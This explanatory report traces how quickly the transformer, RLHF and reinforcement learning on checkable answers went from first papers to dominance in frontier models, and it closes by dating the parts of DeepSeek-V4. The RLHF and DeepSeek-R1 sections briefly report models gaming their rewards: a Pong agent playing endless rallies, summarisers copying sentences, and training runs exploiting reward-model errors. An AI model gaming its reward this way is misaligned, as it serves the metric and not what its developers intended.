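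Convolutional networks dominated image recognition for at least seven years, from 2013 to late 2020, starting 24 years after they were first trained with backpropagation. The end of their dominance is harder to date because the ImageNet contest closed in 2017, so there are no later entries to count, and developers such as OpenAI don't always explain how their models process images.

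## The transformer

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, lets each word of a text draw information from whichever other words are relevant. A year later, most teams in the main machine translation contest were using transformers. Convolutional networks took over image recognition just as fast after AlexNet's win, but they had first been published decades earlier.

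### Reading one word at a time

Before 2017, the standard networks for text were recurrent. A recurrent network processes a sentence word by word and keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, as its memory. After each word, it calculates a new hidden state from that word and the previous hidden state. The most popular kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997 and has adjustable gates that control how much of the old memory to keep.

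Early neural translation systems used two recurrent networks. The first compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the second wrote the translation from that list. These systems did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that the fixed length was the bottleneck, so their system in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) kept a separate list for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, it scored the relevance of every source word, converted the scores into weights that add up to one, and took the weighted average of the lists. They called this attention. It helps with a phrase like "the man", because a system translating into French has to look at "man" before choosing between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'*.

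Attention first appeared in 2014, when it raised the BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 17.8 to 26.8 out of 100. Longer training brought the score to 28.5, but the best alternative, Moses, scored 33.3. Moses was a phrase-based statistical system of the kind Och had helped develop. The system with attention slightly outscored it, 36.2 to 35.6, only on sentences with no words outside the new system's vocabulary.

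Bahdanau and colleagues had added attention to recurrent networks but kept the recurrence, which is slow. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the network can't calculate a hidden state until it has the previous one. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and adding processors doesn't prevent this.

### Attention without recurrence

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and kept the attention. The words of a text attend to each other. The network converts each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it compares that word's query with every key, which gives a score for each word in the text. It then converts the scores into weights and takes the weighted average of the values.

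Take the sentence "The plate broke because it was thin", and suppose that the query for "it" scores 3 against "plate", 1 against "broke", 0 against itself and very little against the rest. The standard conversion, called softmax, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights come to about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the new representation of "it" consists mostly of information about the plate. In matrix form, with all the queries in Q, the keys in K and the values in V, the whole calculation is

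Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The original transformer ran eight of these calculations side by side in each attention layer, so that different ones could pick up different relationships, and it stacked many layers. Because attention by itself ignores word order, the network also adds a code for each word's position.

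A recurrent layer needs 1,000 successive steps to process 1,000 words, while an attention layer processes them all at once, which suits GPUs. Attention also connects any two words in one step, regardless of the distance between them in the text. But it compares every pair of words, so 1,000 words require a million comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples that number.

On a standard English-to-German translation test, the larger of the two transformers scored 28.4. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a group of convolutional networks working together that had taken more than three times as much computation to train. On English to French, the larger transformer scored 41.8, against 41.3 for the best earlier group of models, and took about a fiftieth of the computation to train. The smaller transformer scored only 38.1 on English to French, below several older systems that had taken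 much more computation.

These results count as a clear win on a recognised task, so the transformer first appeared and was first demonstrated in the same paper. One could argue for an earlier first appearance, because other researchers had already applied attention within a single text for reading comprehension and summarisation, though they nearly always combined it with a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues credited their co-author Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to remove the recurrent network. They already planned to try the design on images, audio and video.

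### When it became dominant

The best count of transformer use comes from an annual contest in translating news. In *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018) classed 29 of the 38 systems they classified, or 76%, as transformers, about a year after the transformer was published. Four of the others were recurrent networks with the older form of attention, three were phrase-based and two were rule-based. The share is approximate because some teams combined designs. The University of Edinburgh, for example, mixed transformers with recurrent networks for Estonian and Finnish and used only recurrent networks for its other languages. Bojar and colleagues also tested commercial online translators but didn't know how they worked.

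No equally good count exists for language models in general, because Epoch AI's database does not record architecture. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers 103 transformers and 127 other models from 2012 to 2023, but it does not give yearly shares, and many of the models were far from the frontier.

Judging by the best-known language models, the transformer became dominant in 2018 or 2019. ELMo, an influential model from February 2018, used LSTMs. OpenAI's GPT followed in June and Google's BERT in October, and both were transformers. The leading language models of 2019, including GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, were all transformers, so 2019 is the safer date. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters.

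The shift to transformers came later outside language. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, used an LSTM, so anyone who counts game-playing systems as frontier models might date the transformer's dominance in AI as a whole to 2020. In vision, Dosovitskiy and colleagues still described convolutional networks as dominant in October 2020, so 2021 is the earliest plausible year. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2024 that vision researchers had widely adopted the transformer, but did not say that most vision models used it.

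| The clock starts with | Years to a majority in translation (2018) | Years to a majority of leading language models (2019) | Years to a majority in vision (2021 or later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention for translation (2014) | 4 | 5 | at least 7 |
| the transformer (2017) | 1 | 2 | at least 4 |

A safety researcher could have started studying the architecture of 2019's leading language models two years before they appeared. She could have studied attention for three years before that, but only as an addition to recurrent networks.

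### How large was the advantage?

To explain why the switch happened so quickly, it helps to know how much better the transformer was. Researchers usually measure this as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that technique A reaches some level of performance with training compute C_A, and technique B reaches the same level with C_B. The compute-equivalent gain of B over A is

gain = C_A / C_B

A gain of 3 means that B needs a third of the compute.

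In 2024 the standard estimate came from Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical formula to published results on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of news text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That trend implies about a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency from 2014 to 2023. They credited the transformer with a 7.2-fold gain (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate.

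That formula gave transformers a fixed percentage improvement over other models. As a result, the estimated gain hardly varied with the size of the training run, from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at a thousand times as many. Ho and colleagues warned that real gains might depend much more on scale, and noted that nobody had directly observed a gain of 22,000.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, undid later refinements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the refinements made little difference. Undoing four of them together raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33, although multiplying their separate effects predicted about 3.5. Gundlach and colleagues compared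 this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform even worse than in a Model T. Multiplying separately measured improvements can therefore exaggerate their combined effect.

Since the refinements couldn't account for most of the 22,000, the researchers turned to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. They trained transformers ranging from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs ranging from 1.6 million to about 20 million. All the models learned to predict the next token in the same collection of web pages, with about 40 tokens of training text per parameter. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They based the LSTMs on a strong recipe from 2017 but turned off dropout because it made the results worse.

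The researchers measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. A loss of 5.3 is about as good as guessing among 200 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 4.4 is like guessing among 81. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the trend to the compute that leading projects used in 2017 gave a factor of 77.

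The last figure can be roughly checked against a 2020 estimate by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which Ho and colleagues cite. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. The two numbers are close, though the 2020 estimate involves a different task and an older model that had no attention.

### Why the gain grows

As a network gets more training compute, its loss falls towards a floor set by the unpredictability of the text. Gundlach and colleagues put the floor at 1.9 and found that the loss above it closely followed a power law in compute, with an exponent of −0.093 for the modern transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Doubling the compute therefore removed about 6% of the transformer's loss above the floor, compared with about 4.5% of the LSTM's.

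An invented example shows how much such a small difference in exponents matters. Suppose the loss above the floor is 4 × C^−0.06 for an old technique and 4 × C^−0.08 for a new one, where C is compute measured in units of one small experiment. The new technique needs only C^0.75 units to match the old one at C units, because (C^0.75)^−0.08 equals C^−0.06. It therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor of C^0.25.

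| Compute (C) | Loss above the floor, old technique | Loss above the floor, new technique | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 16 | 3.39 | 3.20 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 1.91 | 10 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 100 |

The two techniques perform equally well in the smallest experiment. At 16 units the new one is about 6% better, a difference that a researcher could easily miss if she had spent years tuning the old technique and a week on the new one. At 100 million units, a laboratory that kept using the old technique would need 100 times as much compute to match the new one.

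Suppose that someone publishes the new technique when the largest projects use 16 units, and that engineers think a tenfold gain is worth rewriting their software for. They will switch when the largest projects reach 10,000 units, a 625-fold increase. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the switch would come after a little over four years. If compute only doubled every two years, it would take almost 19. The technique and the engineers are the same in both cases, so a lead time measured in calendar years partly reflects how fast budgets were growing and chips were improving.

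Training runs in 2017 were already large enough to make the transformer's advantage obvious, so engineers hardly had to wait for larger ones. If we extend the fitted curves to smaller runs, the two architectures tie at very roughly 10¹³ operations, about a millionth of what the larger of the original transformers used. A researcher limited to runs of that size would have had little reason to prefer the transformer.

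Vision transformers likewise caught up with convolutional networks only when trained on very large image collections. Few groups had such collections, which may partly explain why vision switched to transformers years after language did.

Speed probably helped as well. A compute-equivalent gain counts arithmetic operations, not hours, so it leaves out the transformer's ability to process a whole text at once. An LSTM with the same number of operations would leave a GPU idle for part of the time. Hooker's argument about hardware applies here, and the saving in time may have been larger than the measured saving in compute.

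### Small experiments can mislead

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted several advances by whether their benefit depended on compute. The compute-dependent advances either had no effect on a small model or made it slightly worse, while the others improved models of all sizes. All the compute-dependent advances they studied changed the attention mechanism. So a university group that tests new ideas on small models, as most have to, will tend to find the modest improvements and may reject the important ones.

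Testing at several sizes and comparing the slopes can work better. Gundlach and colleagues did their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a GPU Nvidia released in 2017. In principle, somebody could have measured the same slopes in the year the transformer came out. But they would have had to know, out of a very large number of possibilities, which two architectures to compare and how to tune them.

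*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, draws the opposite lesson for large projects. It argues that a technique becomes harder to overlook if its gain grows with compute. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a clumsy version might need 100 times less compute than an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times less, and people would notice. This seems right once someone has built a transformer, but it doesn't show that anyone would think of the idea.

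Forethought also used an earlier version of the paper's figures to separate the effect of compute from the effect of new ideas. With compute growing as it did, efficiency relative to an LSTM improved by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the factor would have been only 155. Most of the improvement thus came from using a few techniques at larger and larger scales, mainly the transformer, but also a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text.

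The transformer may not be the only architecture whose gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 for mixture of experts, but Forethought points to two studies with estimated gains of 7 and 20 at much larger scales. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. The later refinements to the transformer, however, barely changed its slope. Undoing four of them moved the exponent only from −0.093 to −0.089, so growing gains can't explain why engineers adopted them. Some may have spread because they made training more stable.

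### How far to trust the figures

The factor of 77 depends on extrapolation. The largest experiments used on the order of 10¹⁷ operations, so reaching 2017 levels means extending the curves about a hundredfold, and reaching 2 × 10²³ operations, the figure the researchers used for 2025, means extending them about a millionfold. Over that range, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimated gain. For 2023, the revised paper gives a central estimate of 3,360 for the total gain from all the techniques it covers. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, gives totals from 485 to 35,860.

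The estimates have also changed between versions. Forethought quoted gains of about 6, 28 and 91, where the revision has 7.9, 29 and 77. The first two figures in each set come from within or near the range of the experiments. Between them, the advantage grows roughly four- or fivefold in both versions, so the growth seems well supported. The size of the gain at the frontier is much less certain.

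Earlier research is mixed on whether architecture changes the slope. As Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, a 2022 study of translation models found little difference between transformers and mixtures of transformers and LSTMs, although a 2021 study of speech found a steeper slope for transformers. The translation study measured improvement with more data instead of more compute, and its mixed models already contained a lot of attention, so it doesn't directly contradict the evidence for a steeper slope.

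The size of the gap also depends on the choice of LSTM. The experiments used a single layer, which beat two layers at these sizes but might not at larger ones. Researchers have put far more effort into tuning transformers than into scaling up LSTMs, so a better LSTM recipe could narrow the gap. The comparison also leaves out newer recurrent designs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, outperforms transformers for the same training compute. This does not affect the comparison for 2017, when engineers had only the older kind, but it means the measured gap may not apply to recurrence in general. Some recent models combine attention with recurrent layers, and researchers have bet on whether the transformer will keep its lead.

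## Learning from human feedback, and from checkable answers

A transformer trained only to predict the next token, as GPT-3 was, might continue a user's question with more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. Developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects people's preferences. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program computes the reward by comparing the answer with a key or running the model's code against tests. RLHF took about five years to get from its best-known early paper to ChatGPT, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers spread from one company's product to most leading models in about a year.

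### From comparisons to a reward

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and people are inconsistent when they give answers marks out of ten. They find it easier to choose the better of two. RLHF turns those choices into a reward. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

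1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 trained on imitating them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give any answer a score.
3. The imitation-trained model answered 31,000 further prompts. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted its weights to raise the reward model's scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of step 1.

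A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. For each pair, with prompt x, preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts the difference into a probability. Suppose that the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The reward model is then predicting a 73% chance that a person would choose the first, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were the other way round, the predicted chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Only the differences matter, as with chess ratings, which predict a game's result from the gap between two players.

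The penalty in step 3 goes back to Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They replaced the plain score with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times more probable loses 0.3 points. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards strange text that the reward model wrongly scores highly, because nobody compared anything like it. The penalty also helps to keep the text coherent and varied.

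### From Atari games to ChatGPT

The formula for pairwise choices dates from 1952, and by 2011 researchers were training simple agents on people's ratings or rankings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues (2012). Akrour's systems handled only small problems, and their reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues replaced that sum with a deep network and showed people one- or two-second clips instead of complete runs.

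Their paper came out in June 2017, the same month as the transformer, but did not involve language. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the program learned from a person's comparisons of 700 pairs of clips per task, without seeing the real reward, and did nearly as well as one trained on that reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the real score because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q\*bert, the program never got past the first level. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of their time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behavior that is hard to capture in a reward formula.

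They also found an early example of a flawed reward. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies.

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained it to continue stories in a more cheerful or more descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarizing was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, possibly because some contractors judging the summaries treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The contractors preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI,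 improved the method for summaries in 2020.

InstructGPT followed in early 2022. Contractors preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. The supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the full-sized version took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

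Some of that improvement came from imitating the contractors' answers, which isn't reinforcement learning. But the full-sized InstructGPT also beat a model of the same size trained only by imitation, in about 73% of comparisons. The test prompts probably favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results with prompts written for GPT-3, and with contractors who had supplied no training data, so the main finding seems reliable.

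OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2023 RLHF was in general use, including in GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. It is hard to say exactly what share of models used it. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) counted which techniques the ten largest documented language models used as of June 2023, and credited RLHF to the 2017 paper. But they left out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 because the developers had published too little about them. Most of the ten models they included came out before ChatGPT, so a count based on them would make RLHF's dominance look later than it was.

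### Forecasters who built what they forecast

The people best placed to foresee RLHF were the ones building it. The 2017 paper was partly a safety project, and its introduction cites concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match people's values. The InstructGPT paper came from OpenAI's alignment team, whose job was to make models do what people intend.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) dated his first post on the subject to 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to favour the ones they rated highly. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered this impractical because human evaluations were so expensive. He expected the simple version to have problems eventually, for example when people couldn't tell good consequences from bad ones, and wanted to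 get it working so that researchers could study those problems.

This idea was specific and unpopular seven years before ChatGPT, so it looks like impressive foresight. The account is a recollection from after the success, though the dates of the post and the paper are on record. He was less accurate about timing. He planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, and later judged that schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic.

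But suppose an engineer predicts a bridge across a river and then spends seven years building it. The finished bridge shows that she was right about what was feasible, and perhaps about what people would use, but not that she could have predicted a bridge built by somebody else. A safety researcher outside the leading laboratories needs to be able to predict what other people will build.

The strength of RLHF as evidence about foresight therefore depends on whether other people would have developed it anyway. Christiano thought they would have, though later, once it mattered commercially. A critic replied in the comments that when ChatGPT came out, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had set up RLHF, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. If the critic is right, the forecasters largely caused the outcome.

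Earlier work gives Christiano's side some support. Ziegler and colleagues cited other groups that had trained translation and dialogue systems on human feedback, and one group that had independently learned a reward for summaries from human evaluations that same year. So the idea would probably have survived without OpenAI's safety researchers, but it is much less clear that anyone would have applied it to a model of GPT-3's size by 2022.

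RLHF's measured lead time was six years partly because safety researchers also started on the problem early, before there was a market for the solution. If a product team had invented RLHF in 2021 to deal with customers' complaints, and everyone had adopted it by 2023, the lead time would have been two years.

The same researchers also favoured debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with help from AI assistants that handle parts of it. Christiano had expected interesting results from such methods with a fairly small version of GPT-3, but later said he had underestimated the necessary model size by a factor of about 100. Neither method was in general use by the time RLHF was. Counting RLHF alone would therefore exaggerate how often safety researchers pick, or create, the methods that companies adopt.

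Even RLHF's success depended on commercial appeal. Ouyang and colleagues warned that companies might not adopt an alignment technique that made models noticeably worse at other tasks. RLHF did lower scores on some standard language tests, but they could reverse most of the decline by mixing in some of the original training text. Customers got a more useful product with little loss in performance on other tasks, which made RLHF unusually easy to adopt.

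### Rewards from an answer key

Using a program to compute the reward predates RLHF for language models. In 2015, researchers were using reinforcement learning to train translation systems to maximise BLEU. The newer idea is to reward only the final answer, without constraining the reasoning the model writes before it.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) describes a simple version. A model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each of thousands of questions. A program discards the attempts with wrong answers, the original model trains on the rest, and the improved model tries the questions again. If the model gets a question wrong, the program gives it the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to that answer. Zelikman and colleagues showed that keeping only the correct attempts approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer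 and 0 for a wrong one.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the model scored 72.5%, 12.5 points more than the same model trained to answer directly and almost as high as a model 30 times larger. This was a success, but it didn't look like the future of frontier AI, since the tasks were everyday questions, primary-school maths and addition.

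In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but withheld the details. The first detailed public account of such a system at the frontier came in January 2025 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. They trained it on maths, coding and logic problems, using a method called GRPO:

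1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program rewards each answer for being correct and for separating the reasoning from the final result in the required format.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the answers with positive results more probable and the others less so, with limits on how far the model can move.

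Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. Counting only correctness, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, each gets zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO uses the group's average as the expected reward, which PPO would have needed another large network to estimate.

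Guo and colleagues used no reward model at this stage, because they had found that long training runs exploit its errors. They also gave the model no examples of good reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning got much longer, and it increasingly went back to check earlier steps. (The method may deserve slightly less credit than this suggests, since the original training text contained a lot of mathematics and some answers written by OpenAI's models.)

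The output of this model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added rounds of imitation and a second stage of reinforcement learning that included reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 22% |
| OpenAI o1 | 79% | 80% |
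| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 75% |

The 2025 contest is the fairer test because its problems were released after R1 was trained. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, so most of the difference between them comes from the training that followed the base model.

The preferences behind R1's helpfulness reward came from DeepSeek-V3, which compared pairs of answers in place of human judges. So R1 combined checkable answers with much of the RLHF process, but used less human feedback. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage, because longer use led the model to exploit them. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, adding the less reliable rewards late works because the model's reasoning skills are already well established by then.

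Google, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba also had reasoning models by the spring of 2025, and 2025 is the best estimate for when the technique became dominant. That estimate relies on what companies chose to reveal, so it is less certain than the date when the transformer became dominant in translation. The technique is still standard in late 2026, and OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train reasoning models such as GPT-6 Astra. Reasoning models can also do more kinds of tasks. R1 could not use search engines or calculators, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took so long. Leading models now routinely use such tools and do software engineering. Rewards are still harder to design for writing and other work without a clear right answer, so developers also continue to use human preferences.

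### Five years against one

The five-year and one-year lead times differ partly because the first is measured from a research paper and the second from a product.

| The clock starts with | Years to the first frontier model | Years to a majority of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| **RLHF** | (2022) | (2023) |
| early preference learning (2012) | 10 | 11 |
| the deep learning version (2017) | 5 | 6 |
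| InstructGPT (2022) | 0 | 1 |
| **Checkable answers** | (2024) | (2025) |
| STaR (2022) | 2 | 3 |
| o1 (2024) | 0 | 1 |

Both techniques took about a year to spread once they had worked in a leading model. The lead time is six years for RLHF, measured from its 2017 paper, and three years for learning from checkable answers, measured from its 2022 paper. InstructGPT is a cautious choice for RLHF's first demonstration. If the 2020 work on summaries counts instead, RLHF took three years to spread rather than one.

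The quality of the available base models explains much of the remaining difference. In mid-2017 Christiano and a colleague tried RLHF on LSTM language models, but the results were not good enough to pursue. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not exist yet, and for at least two years after the 2017 paper there was no language model worth applying the method to. Training on checkable answers places a stricter requirement on the base model, because a model that never gets a question right earns no reward. Zelikman and colleagues found GPT-2 too weak to start their loop even on arithmetic. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, did not meaningfully improve results on the AIME, but its attempts with models of 32 billion parameters and more did.

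Apart from size, it seems to matter whether the base model already solves some of the problems. DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, which scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. That model came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so it couldn't have learned from o1's reasoning. Someone tracking this in 2022 might have predicted that the technique would work on harder problems as base models improved, but not when.

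Commercial demand also changed. In 2017 nobody was selling a general-purpose chatbot. By the time of InstructGPT, OpenAI had paying customers, and about 57% of their requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where there is no answer key and preferences are the obvious guide. This helps explain when RLHF spread, but not all of its success. Christiano argued that ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations, because its free and convenient interface mattered more. His critic thought RLHF was the main improvement. The 73% result is evidence that RLHF improves answers, but it doesn't show how many people would have used ChatGPT without it. By 2024 several companies were competing for a huge market, so OpenAI's rivals had a strong incentive to copy o1 quickly. They also had engineers and software for reinforcement learning on language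 models, which they had needed to develop for RLHF.

The third difference is secrecy. OpenAI's researchers published their work on RLHF at nearly every stage, including the unimpressive ones, so its lead time is measured from an early point. They must have worked on o1 for some time before its release in September 2024, but a lead time measured from the release leaves that work out. Nobody outside the company can check when they first had a working version, but if it was a year before the release, the time from first success to dominance would be about two years instead of one.

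Public papers from before o1 also left several plausible methods open. DeepSeek tried two of them and dropped both. One was to reward each step of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was right, and the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. The other was to search through possible continuations of the text, as chess and Go programs search through moves, but there were far too many to search. An outside researcher who read about o1 in September 2024 and picked either method would have spent the four months until R1 studying something DeepSeek had abandoned.

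## Dating the components of a recent open-weight model

A lead time measures how long one successful technique took to go from its first paper to dominance. But a frontier model combines dozens of techniques, and a safety researcher planning for a future model wants to know how many of its techniques she can already read about. For a past model, we can answer that by listing its techniques and working out the component age of each.

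DeepSeek-V4 is a useful example because DeepSeek released its weights and described its design in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Sebastian Raschka's online catalogue of model designs, *LLM Architecture Gallery*, gives its release date as 24 April 2026. DeepSeek estimated that the model's reasoning trailed the best closed models by three to six months, so it was near the frontier.

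### Ten parts and their ages

The table dates ten parts of DeepSeek-V4 twice, once for the specific version DeepSeek used and once for the broader technique behind it.

| Part | Version in DeepSeek-V4 | Age in years | Broader technique | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall architecture | Transformer, June 2017 | 8.9 | the same | 8.9 |
| Attention | Compressed sparse and heavily compressed attention, April 2026 | 0 | Attention, September 2014 | 11.6 |
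| Position encoding | RoPE, April 2021 | 5.0 | Position code of the original transformer, June 2017 | 8.9 |
| Normalization | RMSNorm, October 2019 | 6.5 | Layer normalization, July 2016 | 9.8 |
| Activation function | SwiGLU, February 2020 | 6.2 | Gated linear units, December 2016 | 9.3 |
| Mixture of experts | DeepSeekMoE, January 2024 | 2.3 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 35 |
| Connections between layers | Manifold-constrained hyper-connections, December 2025 | 0.3 | Residual connections, December 2015 | 10.4 |
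| Optimizer | Muon, December 2024 | 1.4 | Nesterov momentum, 1983 | 43 |
| Extra training objective | DeepSeek-V3's multi-token prediction, December 2024 | 1.3 | Predicting several tokens at once, January 2020 | 6.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, February 2024 | 2.2 | Policy-gradient learning, 1992 | 34 |

| Published at least | Specific versions | Broader techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years before release | 4 of 10 (40%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
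| 5 years before release | 4 of 10 (40%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| 10 years before release | 0 of 10 (0%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

Apart from the transformer itself, the older components are small. Normalization rescales the numbers passing between layers to keep them in a workable range. RMSNorm does this by dividing each list of numbers by its root mean square, so 3 and 4 become roughly 0.85 and 1.13. SwiGLU computes two lists from the same input and multiplies them element by element, so one controls how much of the other gets through. RoPE rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions in the text. When the network compares a word at position 10 with one at position 7, the effect of the rotations depends only on the gap of three. An engineer can add any of these to a transformer by changing a few lines of code.

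The newest part is the attention mechanism. Standard attention takes a great deal of computation and memory at DeepSeek-V4's maximum length of about a million tokens. In roughly half of V4-Pro's layers, the network merges every 4 tokens into one entry, scores the entries with a quick preliminary calculation, and attends only to the 1,024 with the highest scores. In the other half, it merges every 128 tokens and attends to all the resulting entries, about 8,000 for a text of maximum length. Both kinds of layer also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek calculated that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for stored keys and values.

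DeepSeek also changed the connections between layers. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. Hyper-connections widen this shortcut into parallel streams (four in DeepSeek-V4) and mix them using learned weights. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers, so it required the matrix of mixing weights to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to 1. Each mix is then a weighted average, which can't amplify the signal however many layers repeat it.

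Muon, the optimizer, treats a layer's weights as one matrix instead of a pile of separate numbers. The recent adjustments to that matrix usually have a few strong directions and many weak ones, and Muon makes them all about equally strong. DeepSeek's version first scales the matrix so that no direction has a size above 1, then repeatedly replaces each size s with

as + bs³ + cs⁵

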